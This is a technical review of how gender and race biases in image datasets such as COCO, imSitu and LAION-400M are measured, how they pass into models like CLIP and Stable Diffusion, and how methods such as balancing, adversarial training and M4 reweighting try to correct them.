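Label to gender: P(predicted gender | true label) − P(gender | true label)

A positive value means a stronger association than in the training data. A label counts as associated with a gender if the two occur together more often than they would if they were independent, which avoids the oven problem. Of the two values, the gender-to-label one is closer to a comparison between data association bias and model association bias.

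To test the new measure, they masked the people in COCO photographs. The old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people's gender increased the bias overall. With the new measure, amplification from gender to label fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, while amplification from label to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to guess the hidden person's gender from the objects.

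### Leakage, and what balancing did to it

A model that never predicts gender cannot make errors in the label-to-gender direction, but its output can still reveal gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured this by training a second classifier, the attacker, to guess from that output alone whether an image shows a man or a woman.

Dataset leakage is the accuracy of an attacker that predicts gender from only an image's true labels. Model leakage is the accuracy of a new attacker given only the model's output. Both attackers are trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%. Dataset leakage was 67.72% for COCO and 68.26% for imSitu, which means the attacker guessed gender correctly about two times in three from a list of objects in COCO or the name of an activity in imSitu.

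Comparing dataset leakage with model leakage directly would be unfair, because a model's mistakes hide some of the information in the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, matched that of the model's predictions. They then measured dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage. It measures how much more the model's output reveals about gender than it would if the model's mistakes were random.

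They then balanced the data by deleting images, so that for every label y

1/α < (number of men with y) / (number of women with y) < α

With α = 2, neither gender can appear more than twice as often as the other with any label. With α = 1, both must appear equally often. Each imSitu image has only one activity, so balancing the dataset only required deleting images of the more common gender. Deleting a COCO image changes the counts for every object in it, so balancing COCO required going through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the limit. The lowest ratio this could reach was 1.08.

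| Data | Men | Women | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 8,885 | 6,588 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 9.7 | 52.0 |
| COCO, α = 1 | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, all | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
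| imSitu, α = 2 | 10,265 | 8,884 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 75.5 | 19.7 | 36.4 |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 7,342 | 7,342 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

In the α = 1 splits, women appear in about half of the images overall and about half of those with each label, so the representation bias and the association bias for single labels are close to zero. Dataset leakage fell almost to chance, but the attacker still guessed gender correctly from the model's output 63% of the time on COCO and 75% of the time on imSitu, and amplification was slightly higher than before balancing.

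Wang and colleagues conclude that balancing does not meaningfully reduce amplification. This is true of the difference between the two leakages, but balancing did lower the model leakage itself, by seven points on COCO and only two on imSitu. Leakage is also broader than association bias, because an attacker can infer gender from any pattern in the output, including patterns across several labels.

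Their explanation is that the models use features that correlate with gender but are unlabeled, and so cannot be balanced directly. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women, a model could treat children as a sign of cooking and over-predict cooking for women.

Their remedy was adversarial training. A critic network tries to predict gender from the main model's internal representation of the image. The main model trains to recognise objects or activities and, at the same time, to make the critic fail:

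model's loss = recognition loss − λ × critic's loss

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender. The method worked best when applied at the last convolutional layer of the network. On the full COCO data, amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points and F1 fell by 1.2 points. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points and F1 fell by 2.3 points. Combining adversarial training with the α = 1 data reduced amplification further, to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu. But F1, which the smaller α = 1 datasets had already lowered, fell further, from 42.9 to 39.0 on COCO and from 33.9 to 30.4 on imSitu.

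Blacking out faces in COCO images reduced model leakage only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Blacking out the whole box around each person reduced it to 64.0%, about as far as adversarial training did, but with a larger drop in F1. F1 fell by 12 points because the boxes also covered many of the objects.

### Combinations of labels

Balancing single labels also misses combinations of them. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) found in *Men Also Do Laundry* that men in imSitu outnumber women both among people unloading things and among people indoors, but that most people unloading things indoors are women. The men tend to unload packages outdoors, while the women tend to unload laundry or dishes indoors.

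To show that a model can exploit such combinations, they used images of handwritten digits. They split the ten digits into two equal groups and turned some of the corner pixels white to serve as labels. Each white pixel appeared equally often with both groups, but when the first two pixels were both white, the image belonged to one group 80% of the time. In the trained model's predictions, this rose to 92%. For another pair, it rose from 80% to 99%. Measures based on one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

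They then repeated COCO and imSitu images until each gender had between 47.5% and 52.5% of the images for every label. On COCO, the share of the more common gender changed by 5.5 points on average for single objects, and by 21.9 points when the average included combinations of objects. On imSitu, the figures were 1.3 and 9.4 points.

These averages are weaker evidence of amplification than they seem, because they ignore the direction of the change. With the signs kept, the COCO average including combinations was −16.3 points, so the model's predictions were less skewed than the data overall. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang defend ignoring the sign by arguing that reductions can also do harm, for instance if a model rarely recognises women who are typing. That is a reasonable concern, but it is a different problem from exaggerating a stereotype.

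Rare combinations also add noise. A combination that appears only once in the training set and once in the test set counts as much as a common one. The largest change on COCO was 100 points, for photographs with a bus and a banana. Under the measure's definition, a change that large is possible only if all the training examples show one gender and all the predictions the other. The experiment with digits is more convincing because the researchers had introduced the association themselves and could see it increase.

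In a separate comparison of remedies, the average change including combinations was 14.5 points on COCO without any correction. Repeating images to balance single labels lowered it to 14.0, while a method that deletes images raised it to 17.2. On imSitu, the deletion method lowered it from 37.5 to 16.2. Balancing single labels can therefore help with combinations, but not reliably.

### Later tests of balanced data

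Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, measured leakage again on COCO subsets with the same numbers of men and women as two of the earlier splits, and found much less amplification than the original study. For a vision transformer, amplification was 0.06 points on the subset with the α = 1 counts, compared with 10.4 in the original study, and 3.7 points on the subset with the α = 2 counts, compared with 9.7.

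The models and attackers differed, so this is not an exact replication, but it casts doubt on the size of the original effect. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker yes-or-no labels for the dataset but raw numerical scores for the model, and scores contain more information. If a model gives "handbag" a score of 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men, an attacker can use the difference even though the model would answer "no handbag" both times. Some of the ten points may therefore come from this difference in format.

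Tokas and colleagues found that models trained on balanced data still use the background to predict gender. On the balanced COCO subset, they estimated that 46% of a gender prediction came from pixels outside the person, rising to 49% when they covered the person completely. The model relied partly on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 labelled objects in the subset. The 2017 measure cannot detect this, because it only counts labels for which one gender has more than half of the images, and a perfectly balanced dataset has none. However, the test examines how a model predicts gender from a scene, so it does not show that gender changes which objects the model recognises.

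For that direction, they used imSitu to estimate how sensitive nine models' activity predictions were to gender. Five of the models were less sensitive when trained on balanced data than when trained on a less balanced subset, and four were more sensitive. The balanced subset was also smaller, so balancing may not explain all of these differences, but there was no consistent improvement.

Tokas and colleagues' own measure, directional predictability amplification (DPA), uses an attacker in each direction and divides the difference between model bias and dataset bias by their sum. DPA can confuse representation bias with association bias. If 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants get a job, the hiring rate is 25% for both groups, so there is no association bias. Under DPA, the dataset would still count as biased because the groups differ in size. Tokas and colleagues recommend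 the measure from *Directional Bias Amplification* for such cases.

A more direct way to deal with unlabelled objects is to give both genders the same backgrounds. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) erased the people from COCO photographs and used an image generator to fill the gaps with a synthetic woman in one copy and a synthetic man in another. They made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best matched the prompt and preserved the original objects and colours. Everything outside the erased area, such as skis or children, then appears equally often with women and men, labelled or not.

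They compared this with other methods by training a ResNet-50 classifier and testing it on real photographs. Besides leakage amplification, they measured how unevenly the model predicted "man" and "woman" when they hid the people in the photographs. A ratio of 1 means it predicted both equally often.

| Training method | Leakage amplification | Ratio of gender guesses | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
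| Original data | 13.4 | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| Repeating images | 9.7 | 3.8 | 62.6 |
| Deleting images | 12.2 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial training | 3.3 | not applicable | 63.3 |
| Synthetic people | 7.5 | 1.1 | 66.0 |

Both forms of balancing helped but left most of the leakage in place and made the model less accurate. Deleting images made the gender guesses more even than repeating images did, but left more leakage. The synthetic people almost eliminated the gender skew in the guesses with little loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that unlabelled background features matter. But they removed less than half of the leakage amplification. The generator may draw men and women differently, and the people in the real test photographs still differ in clothing and pose. Adversarial training left the least leakage but lowered precision by about three points.

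Balancing had different effects on different captioning models. Hirota and colleagues removed gendered words from generated and human captions, then measured how much better an attacker could guess gender from the generated ones. Balancing by repeating images reduced this excess from 4.7 to 1.6 for one model but raised it from 2.2 to 3.5 for another, ClipCap.

Captions that balance objects by gender can still associate gender with other words, such as verbs. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) selected human-written COCO captions so that a bed, a frisbee and an umbrella each appeared in 50 captions about men and 50 about women. They then skewed the verbs by gender. In the mildest version, 30 of the bed captions about men described them lying and 20 described them sitting, and these numbers were reversed for women. In the most extreme version,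 the split was 45 to 5.

Measures based on gender and object labels detected no bias in any version. An attacker given the captions without their gendered words predicted the gender correctly 64% of the time in the mildest version and 89% in the most extreme one. This is close to the 60% and 90% expected from always guessing the gender that goes with the verb. Although the object labels were perfectly balanced, a model trained on these captions could still learn to associate men with lying on beds and women with sitting on them.

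## LAION-400M: counting people, counting associations and predicting model bias

COCO and imSitu are small enough for people to label by hand. LAION-400M is thousands of times larger and has no labels for the people in it, so researchers who wanted to trace a model's bias to web data often had to use stand-ins such as employment statistics. Girrbach and colleagues used their automatic labels to count how often each group appears in LAION-400M and which words appear with it. They then tested whether the counts predict bias in models trained on this dataset or similar ones.

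### Labelling 200 million people

To find the people to label, the researchers ran YOLO11, an object detector that draws a box around each person, on every image they could still download. They set a low confidence threshold so that the detector would miss fewer people, though it also drew more false boxes. One annotator checked 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5% of them, a box around something other than a person in 10%, and a person without a box in 7.5%. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels because, below that size, automatic gender labels match human ones less than 90% of the time. This left 199.9 million of about 277 million boxes.

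The three multimodal models that supplied the gender classifier's training labels agreed on about 73% of a sample of three million boxes. For race/ethnicity, the researchers searched the captions for country names and other terms linked to seven groups, and took a million crops of people per group. They kept a crop for training only if all three models chose the group the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the crops in the search for Black people, but only 2.7% in the search for Latino people. The resulting classifier gave the expected label for 87% of held-out crops, and agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

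The search terms may have affected what the classifier learned. If pictures captioned with the names of Middle Eastern countries often show headscarves or military uniforms, the classifier can treat these as signs that a person is Middle Eastern. It would then apply that label more readily to people in news photographs of a war. Some of the associations described below would therefore come from the labelling.

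### The headcount

About 42% of the boxes contain men and 35% contain women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men therefore make up about 55% of the boxes labelled male or female, a representation bias of 0.05 if the target is one half. White people are the largest race/ethnicity group, at about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes are marked "unclear" for race/ethnicity, so White people account for well over half of the rest. In tests, the classifier marked White people as "unclear" more often than other groups, which led Girrbach and colleagues to suspect that the true White share is higher. But its scores for "Black" and "unclear" also rose and fell together across the full dataset, so it may be marking Black people as "unclear" too.

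A headcount like this depends heavily on the classifier. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar ran two classifiers on the same 79,902 faces for *Unmasking LAION-5B*. One classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, depending on the part of the dataset, and the other classified more than 70% as male. The sampling error was about half a percentage point, but the choice of classifier changed the result by at least nine points, which is more than the gap between men and women in the LAION-400M audit.

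The two classifiers' results agreed more closely on how gender relates to facial expression than on how it relates to race. Both showed men overrepresented among angry and disgusted faces and women among happy ones. But one classifier's results showed fewer Black women than expected if gender and race were independent, while the other's showed slightly more.

### Dividing by the baseline

To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words such as "robber", "fraud" and "terrorist". They left out images with mixed or unclear labels and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the dataset as a whole:

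relative change = P(group | word) / P(group) − 1

A value of +100% means a group's share doubles when the caption contains one of the words. Men's share rose by 57%, Black people's by 51% and Middle Eastern people's by 206%, while White people's fell by 22%.

A raw count would have hidden most of this. With four White people for every Black person in the dataset, the crime-related images still show about twice as many White people as Black people. Dividing by the baseline corrects for the difference in numbers. By Bayes' rule,

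P(group | word) / P(group) = P(word | group) / P(word)

The right-hand side compares how often the word appears with the group to how often it appears overall. Adding more pictures of the group with the same mix of captions does not change P(word | group).

It does change P(word), because P(word) is an average weighted by group size. The measure therefore still depends partly on headcount, as in the earlier collection of 700 men and 300 women.

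| | Share who are engineers | Relative change | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, original | 40% | +29% | 0.25 |
| Women, original | 10% | −68% | −1.13 |
| Men, groups balanced | 40% | +60% | 0.47 |
| Women, groups balanced | 10% | −60% | −0.92 |

Balancing the groups doubled the men's relative change without altering the rate of engineers in either group. The last column is the logarithm of the same ratio, so it has the same weakness:

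PMI(group, word) = log [P(group, word) / (P(group) P(word))] = log (1 + relative change)

Comparing two groups with each other solves the problem, because P(word) cancels. In the example, (1 + 0.29) / (1 − 0.68) and (1 + 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) are both about four, which is the ratio of the men's rate to the women's. The same calculation gives a rough comparison for the crime words.

| Group | Relative change with crime words | Rate of crime words compared with White people |
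|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.9 times |
| Black | +51% | 1.9 times |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.5 times |
| Latino | +19% | 1.5 times |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.4 times |
| East Asian | −22% | equal |
| White | −22% | equal |

The percentage increase for men is not comparable with those for small groups, because a group's share cannot exceed 100%. A group that starts at 55% can rise by at most 82%, while one that starts at 3% can rise by more than 3,000%. Men's increase of 57% is therefore close to the maximum.

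These numbers are based on words in captions, and a caption can contain a crime word without describing the person in the picture as a criminal. The person could be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. Some of the listed crime words, such as "battery" and "warrant", also have meanings unrelated to crime.

### Sentiment and topics

For a broader measure, the researchers scored the captions with VADER, a program that uses a word list and a few rules to rate how positive or negative a text is. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of the captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. The difference, 0.12, is an association bias in the sense defined earlier. Images of Middle Eastern people had the highest rate of negative captions, at 40%.

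A separate hate-speech classifier gave higher scores to captions for images of women. This is partly because its training focused on hate against women and immigrants. Many of the highest scores also went to sexual content. Still, the result shows that a single sentiment score can make a group look better treated than it is.

Girrbach and colleagues looked for topics associated with each of 14 combinations of gender and race/ethnicity. They had a multimodal model describe every person, turned the descriptions into vectors, and trained sparse autoencoders to break each vector down into a small number of recurring features. They then matched each feature to the closest of 2,392 topic names and used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more often than expected it appeared with each group.

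Some of the strongest associations were between Black men and basketball (1.46), Middle Eastern men and firearms (1.40), and South Asian women and Hinduism (2.13). With natural logarithms, a value of 1.40 means the pair appeared together about four times as often as expected. The method also produced noise. "Curling" and "volcanic eruption" scored highly for Black women, and "Java (programming language)" scored highly for Southeast Asian people because of the island of the same name.

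The top topics for White people were general ones such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, and none scored above 0.80. Girrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that White people are the largest group, so they have the most influence on the average and cannot differ from it by much.

### From data to models

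The researchers then tested whether these associations reappear in trained models. They took words for kinds of people from two published lists. The first comes from a study of online image search and contains roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The second, So-B-IT, also includes many adjectives. After dropping words with fewer than 100 captions, they had 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

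For each word, they collected the captions that contain it and whose images show only women or only men. The share of these images that show women is the measure of data bias. For CLIP, they compared the word's text vector with the image vectors of a set F of women and a set M of men:

d(word) = [mean similarity to F − mean similarity to M] / standard deviation over F and M

A value of 0.5 means the word is closer to the pictures of women by half a standard deviation. Such scores are related to how a model behaves in use. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, calculated similar scores for how strongly a model associates a face with pleasant or unpleasant words, and compared them with the words the model retrieved for that face. Across 114 analyses of this and related kinds, the average rank correlation was 0.83. Some of this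 agreement arises because the scores and the retrieval use the same similarities.

Girrbach and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, with "A picture of a sailor" and the equivalent for every other word. They aimed for 100 images per word, each showing exactly one person of clear gender, and calculated the share that showed women.

They fitted a straight line from data bias to model bias and reported R², the proportion of the variation between words that the line accounts for. With the first word list, R² for CLIP was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women they used, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself. R² was lower for the So-B-IT words, probably because captions often use adjectives for things other than people. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

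Girrbach and colleagues call this "first-order bias transfer". By "first-order" they mean a direct link, in which the word and the gender occur together. But in the statistical sense used so far, a co-occurrence is a second-order quantity, and only a group's share of the data is first-order. Their "second-order" transfer runs through other words, for example when a job title often appears beside a word that often appears with women.

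The test therefore concerns association bias, although its measure of data bias, the share of women, reflects both representation bias and association bias. All the words come from the same dataset, so the surplus of men affects each of them, and the line's intercept absorbs most of the effect. R² would not change if a model favoured men more by the same amount for every word, so the fit cannot show whether the surplus of men in the data gives CLIP a male default.

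The points around the line suggest a bias toward men. In CLIP, words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to be closer to the pictures of men. Stable Diffusion generates mostly men even for many words that appear mostly with women.

### What the fit shows about cause

R² measures how well the words' bias in the data predicts the order and spacing of their bias in the model, regardless of scale. It would be 1 whether a model doubled or halved every association in its training data. An R² of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the model's bias came from the data, and it does not show how much of a bias passes from data to model or whether the model amplifies it.

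In one version of their abstract, Girrbach and colleagues write that co-occurrences can "linearly explain" 60 to 70% of gender bias, and in another they write that a linear fit "predicts" it. The second wording is safer because they did not train a new model on changed data to test the effect.

The labelling could also have raised the correlation. The gender classifier is a fine-tuned version of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and it sometimes infers gender from clothing. If the classifier and CLIP have learned the same stereotype about a uniform, it will appear in both the data and model measurements. Such errors appear to be uncommon, based on the human check, so they probably account for only a small part of the correlation.

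Girrbach and colleagues also examined two narrower sets of words, 59 about crime and 42 about personality. They measured data bias as the difference between how often a word appears with women and with men, which is the formula for association bias. Almost all the crime words leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, but the correlation between data bias and model bias was weak within each set. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. Lack of variation is another likely reason, because there is little difference to predict when nearly every word leans the same way.

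Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, although the relationship does look curved. For words very strongly associated with men in the data, CLIP's bias grows faster than the line predicts, and the gender shares in Stable Diffusion's images seem to shift towards all men or all women. The researchers expect more progress from including indirect associations, which were left out of the test.

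The results for race/ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the images captioned with the words show people who are not White. If a group appears in 2% of the images, a word with 100 captions will have about two images of that group, and one more image would raise its count by half. Errors this large would hide even a strong relationship, so representation bias makes association bias harder to measure.

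A study of objects offers somewhat stronger evidence that CLIP depends on co-occurrence. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated pointwise mutual information for pairs of words in LAION-400M captions. They then generated 200,000 images, each combining an object that CLIP had to identify with a second item. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest mutual information than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between accuracy and mutual information was 0.97. This correlation must describe averages over many images, since a single answer is either right or wrong, so it is not comparable with Girrbach and colleagues' correlations for individual words.

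Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs. CLIP's accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appears in captions with the main object than when it often does. Because the researchers controlled the combinations, differences between the original photographs are unlikely to explain the gap. They changed only the test images, so the experiment shows that CLIP is sensitive to unusual combinations, but not what it would have learned from different data.

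Qu and Xie also tested two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One used a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, and the other used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a private dataset. Word pairs in LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of both about equally well. They suggest that web datasets share many of the same patterns. This supports using LAION-400M to study Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B. It also means that a dataset can predict a model's behaviour even if the model wasn't trained on it, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model learned the behaviour from that dataset.

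### Comparing models trained on different datasets

Girrbach and colleagues compared many words within one dataset. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used 26 tests of whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or images, for example European American names compared with African American names. A positive score means the association matches one documented in humans.

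They then fitted a regression to predict all 3,406 scores from dataset family, architecture, number of parameters and dataset size. Only the dataset family had a significant effect. Compared with models trained on Conceptual 12M (CC12M), scores were 0.33 standard deviations higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, a family of datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality.

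The regression does not show which property of a dataset matters, because Ghate and colleagues did not measure what the datasets contain. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifiers on CC12M and found a mix of people similar to that in LAION-400M, with somewhat more White people, so the mix of people is unlikely to explain the lower scores. Ghate and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that CC12M's builders may have helped by replacing people's names in the captions with a generic "person" token. This would weaken associations without changing who appears in the pictures.

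Some of these scores are also hard to call bias. The 26 tests include comparisons of flowers with insects and of musical instruments with weapons, and these gave the largest scores. A model that learns more from its data will probably learn that people like flowers better than insects. Scores on these tests correlated with the models' general performance, at between 0.44 and 0.82. For gender, two of the four correlations were negative, meaning that the better models associated men more strongly with pleasantness. The high coefficient for DFN may therefore partly reflect good training on subjects unrelated to people.

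The conclusion that architecture and model size don't matter may not hold for individual datasets. According to *Data Matters Most* (2025), a larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP models but increased both gender and racial skew in models trained on LAION data. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average over many datasets.

Filtered data looks much better on another kind of test. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured how accurate 194 models are for the group on which they do worst. One task was to recognise blond hair, where the worst group is usually blond men. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFN-5B had the highest average accuracy for the worst group, 86.2%. Another task was to identify types of car against misleading backgrounds. Models trained on a related filtered dataset scored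 78.7% for the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, although the models also differed in other ways.

The two sets of results are compatible because worst-group accuracy measures unequal error rates, while the embedding tests measure associations. A model can recognise a blond man's hair colour correctly and still place men further from pleasant words than it places women. Filtering for quality may improve worst-group accuracy without weakening these associations.

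## Multi-Modal Moment Matching: an algorithm that corrects both biases

In the collection of 1,000 photographs, four weights were enough to correct both biases. Web data has many occupations, overlapping groups and billions of pairs, so a developer cannot work out a weight for every combination by hand. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) for this situation. A moment here is an average such as E[s] or E[s·y], and M4 is meant to bring both kinds to chosen values. It leaves the images and captions unchanged and gives each pair a weight q, the probability of keeping that pair in the training set.

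### Two constraints that belong together

With s_k, y_r and π_k defined as before, the weights should satisfy

|E[q(s_k − π_k)]| ≤ ε_R for every group k

|E[q(s_k − π_k)y_r]| ≤ ε_D for every group k and label r

where ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The first constraint limits representation bias. An example with the group adds q(1 − π_k) to the average and an example without it subtracts qπ_k, so the two cancel when the group's weighted share equals the target.

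The second constraint applies the same sum to only the examples that carry label r. Taken alone, it requires the group to make up a share π_k of those examples, which is not the same as having no association. Suppose 100 of 300 women and 100 of 700 men are engineers, and the target is one half. Women are half of the engineers, so the constraint holds, yet 33% of the women and 14% of the men are engineers. The constraint can also fail when there is no association. Kamiran and Calders' weights removed the association in the earlier example, but women remained 30% of the engineers, so the expression in the second constraint was 0.093 − 0.5 × 0.31 = −0.062.

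To see how the constraints fit together, write E_q for an average over the weighted data, so that E_q[x] = E[qx]/E[q]. Then

E_q[(s − π)y] = covariance of s and y + (E_q[s] − π) × E_q[y]

The last term is zero when the group's share is exactly on target. The association constraint measures covariance only in that case, and for yes-or-no variables a covariance of zero means independence. M4 therefore solves for both constraints at once. If the share is slightly off target, part of that error ends up in the association constraint, in proportion to how common the label is.

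The tolerances need to be set carefully when labels or groups are rare. With weights of at most 1, an occupation found in fewer than one in 1,000 examples meets a tolerance of 0.001 regardless of who appears in its pictures. Covariance is the gap between the two rates multiplied by p(1 − p), so a covariance of 0.001 still permits a gap of ten percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

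### What M4 minimises

Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, and sometimes none can. M4 chooses the weights that minimise

½ E[u(q − η)²] + V × (sum of all violations)

subject to E[q] = η and 0 ≤ q ≤ Q. A violation is the amount by which one of the averages exceeds its tolerance, and V sets how heavily violations count. The sampling rate η is the share of the data that the developer wants to keep, and the first term holds the weights close to it. The utility u is an optional score for each example, such as image quality. A high u makes it more expensive to move an example's weight away from η, so M4 makes more of its changes to low-quality pairs. Q is the largest weight allowed, which is 1 when the weights are probabilities.

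For the 1,000 photographs and an even target, the highest rate at which both biases can be zero is 0.6. Each photograph of a woman then gets a weight of 1, each of a male engineer 0.107, and each of any other man 0.643. On average, this keeps 30 photographs of male engineers and 270 of other men, the same numbers as when we deleted photographs by hand.

If the developer insists on keeping 90% of the photographs, no weights can satisfy the constraints, because half of the 900 photographs kept would have to show women and only 300 do. M4 still returns an answer, since it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. With a large V, it keeps all the women, all 420 men who are not engineers and 180 of the 280 male engineers. The representation bias falls only from 0.20 to 0.17, and the association bias from 0.30 to 0.20.

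Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied M4 to WebLI, Google's collection of web images with alt-text, and set η to 90%, the highest rate at which the constraints could be met. One likely reason so little data was lost is that many web images show no people and no occupation, so removing them does little to correct either bias.

### One example at a time

M4 stores a vector v with one number for each side of each constraint and calculates the weights from it, so it does not have to store a weight for every pair. When one side of a constraint is violated, its number goes up, and pairs that contribute to the violation get lower weights.

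The bias vector a records how an example affects each constraint. A limit on an absolute value is really two limits, one above zero and one below, so each combination of group and label needs two entries:

(s_k − π_k)y_r − ε_D and −(s_k − π_k)y_r − ε_D

Each group needs two more:

s_k − π_k − ε_R and −(s_k − π_k) − ε_R

With m groups and c labels, the vector has 2m(c + 1) entries. M4 later multiplies the vector by q, so subtracting the tolerance inside it makes the tolerance apply to averages over the weighted data.

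If every photograph shows one man or one woman, the men's constraints repeat the women's, so the vector needs only four entries. For a photograph of a woman engineer, with a target of 0.5 and tolerances of 0.01, the vector is (0.49, −0.51, 0.49, −0.51). The first entry is positive because the photograph adds to any surplus of women among the engineers, and the second is negative because the photograph reduces any shortage. The last two entries do the same for the whole collection.

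For each example, M4 then goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the bias vector a.
2. Set the weight to q = η − (v·a + μ)/u, replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above Q with Q.
3. Update the prices: v ← v + τ(q/η)a.
4. Update the common adjustment: μ ← μ + τ(q/η − 1).

τ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. When weights run too high, the adjustment μ rises and lowers all later weights, which keeps the average weight at η. The published pseudocode uses two extra terms, α and β, for the cut-offs in step 2.

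The derivation also requires each constraint's Lagrange multiplier to stay between 0 and V. The pseudocode lists V among its settings but never uses it, so anyone who implements M4 from the paper has to add this limit to step 3. The limit also makes the constraints soft, because when a constraint cannot be met, its multiplier rises to V and stays there.

Suppose M4 starts with all constraint multipliers and μ at zero, with η = 0.6, τ = 0.1 and u = 1, and the first photograph shows a male engineer. M4 gives the photograph a weight of 0.6, then updates the multipliers to (0, 0.049, 0, 0.049), setting negative values to zero. The two multipliers for shortages of women are now positive, so the weights of all later photographs change.

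| Photograph | Bias vector | Weight at the start | After one update | Final weight, zero tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, engineer | (0.49, −0.51, 0.49, −0.51) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Woman, other | (−0.01, −0.01, 0.49, −0.51) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Man, engineer | (−0.51, 0.49, −0.51, 0.49) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Man, other | (−0.01, −0.01, −0.51, 0.49) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best possible value of the objective if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of examples processed. The remaining error shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√t. The biases may not reach zero even at the best possible value of the objective.

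The number of examples needed grows at most with the fourth power of Qmc/η. The researchers conclude that convergence is fast because there are usually few groups and labels, but the bound does not guarantee this. With two genders and ten occupations, each labelled once from the image and once from the caption, m = 4 and c = 20, and the bound is about 60 million examples, ignoring constant factors. In some experiments, the researchers also use 42 proxies, which are objects such as briefcases that link gender to occupations. If these also had labels from both sources, the bound would rise to about 46 billion. This is a worst case, so the real number may be far lower.

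Once the multipliers have converged, M4 can calculate the weight of any new pair from its labels. In the example with ten occupations, it stores 169 numbers, no matter how many pairs there are.

### Why image and caption labels stay separate

The image and caption labels that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use can be incomplete or wrong. Even reputable websites often lack alt-text, and an image classifier can mislabel a female astronaut as a housewife in an orange jumpsuit. The image and caption labels can also contradict each other. For a picture captioned as a male doctor asleep on a couch, the classifier detected a perceived woman and no profession.

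In the earlier example of eight images, merging the two sets of labels made an association disappear. The full table shows how. A merged label is 1 wherever either source has a 1.

| Example | Group (image) | Occupation (image) | Group (caption) | Occupation (caption) | Group (merged) | Occupation (merged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
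| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

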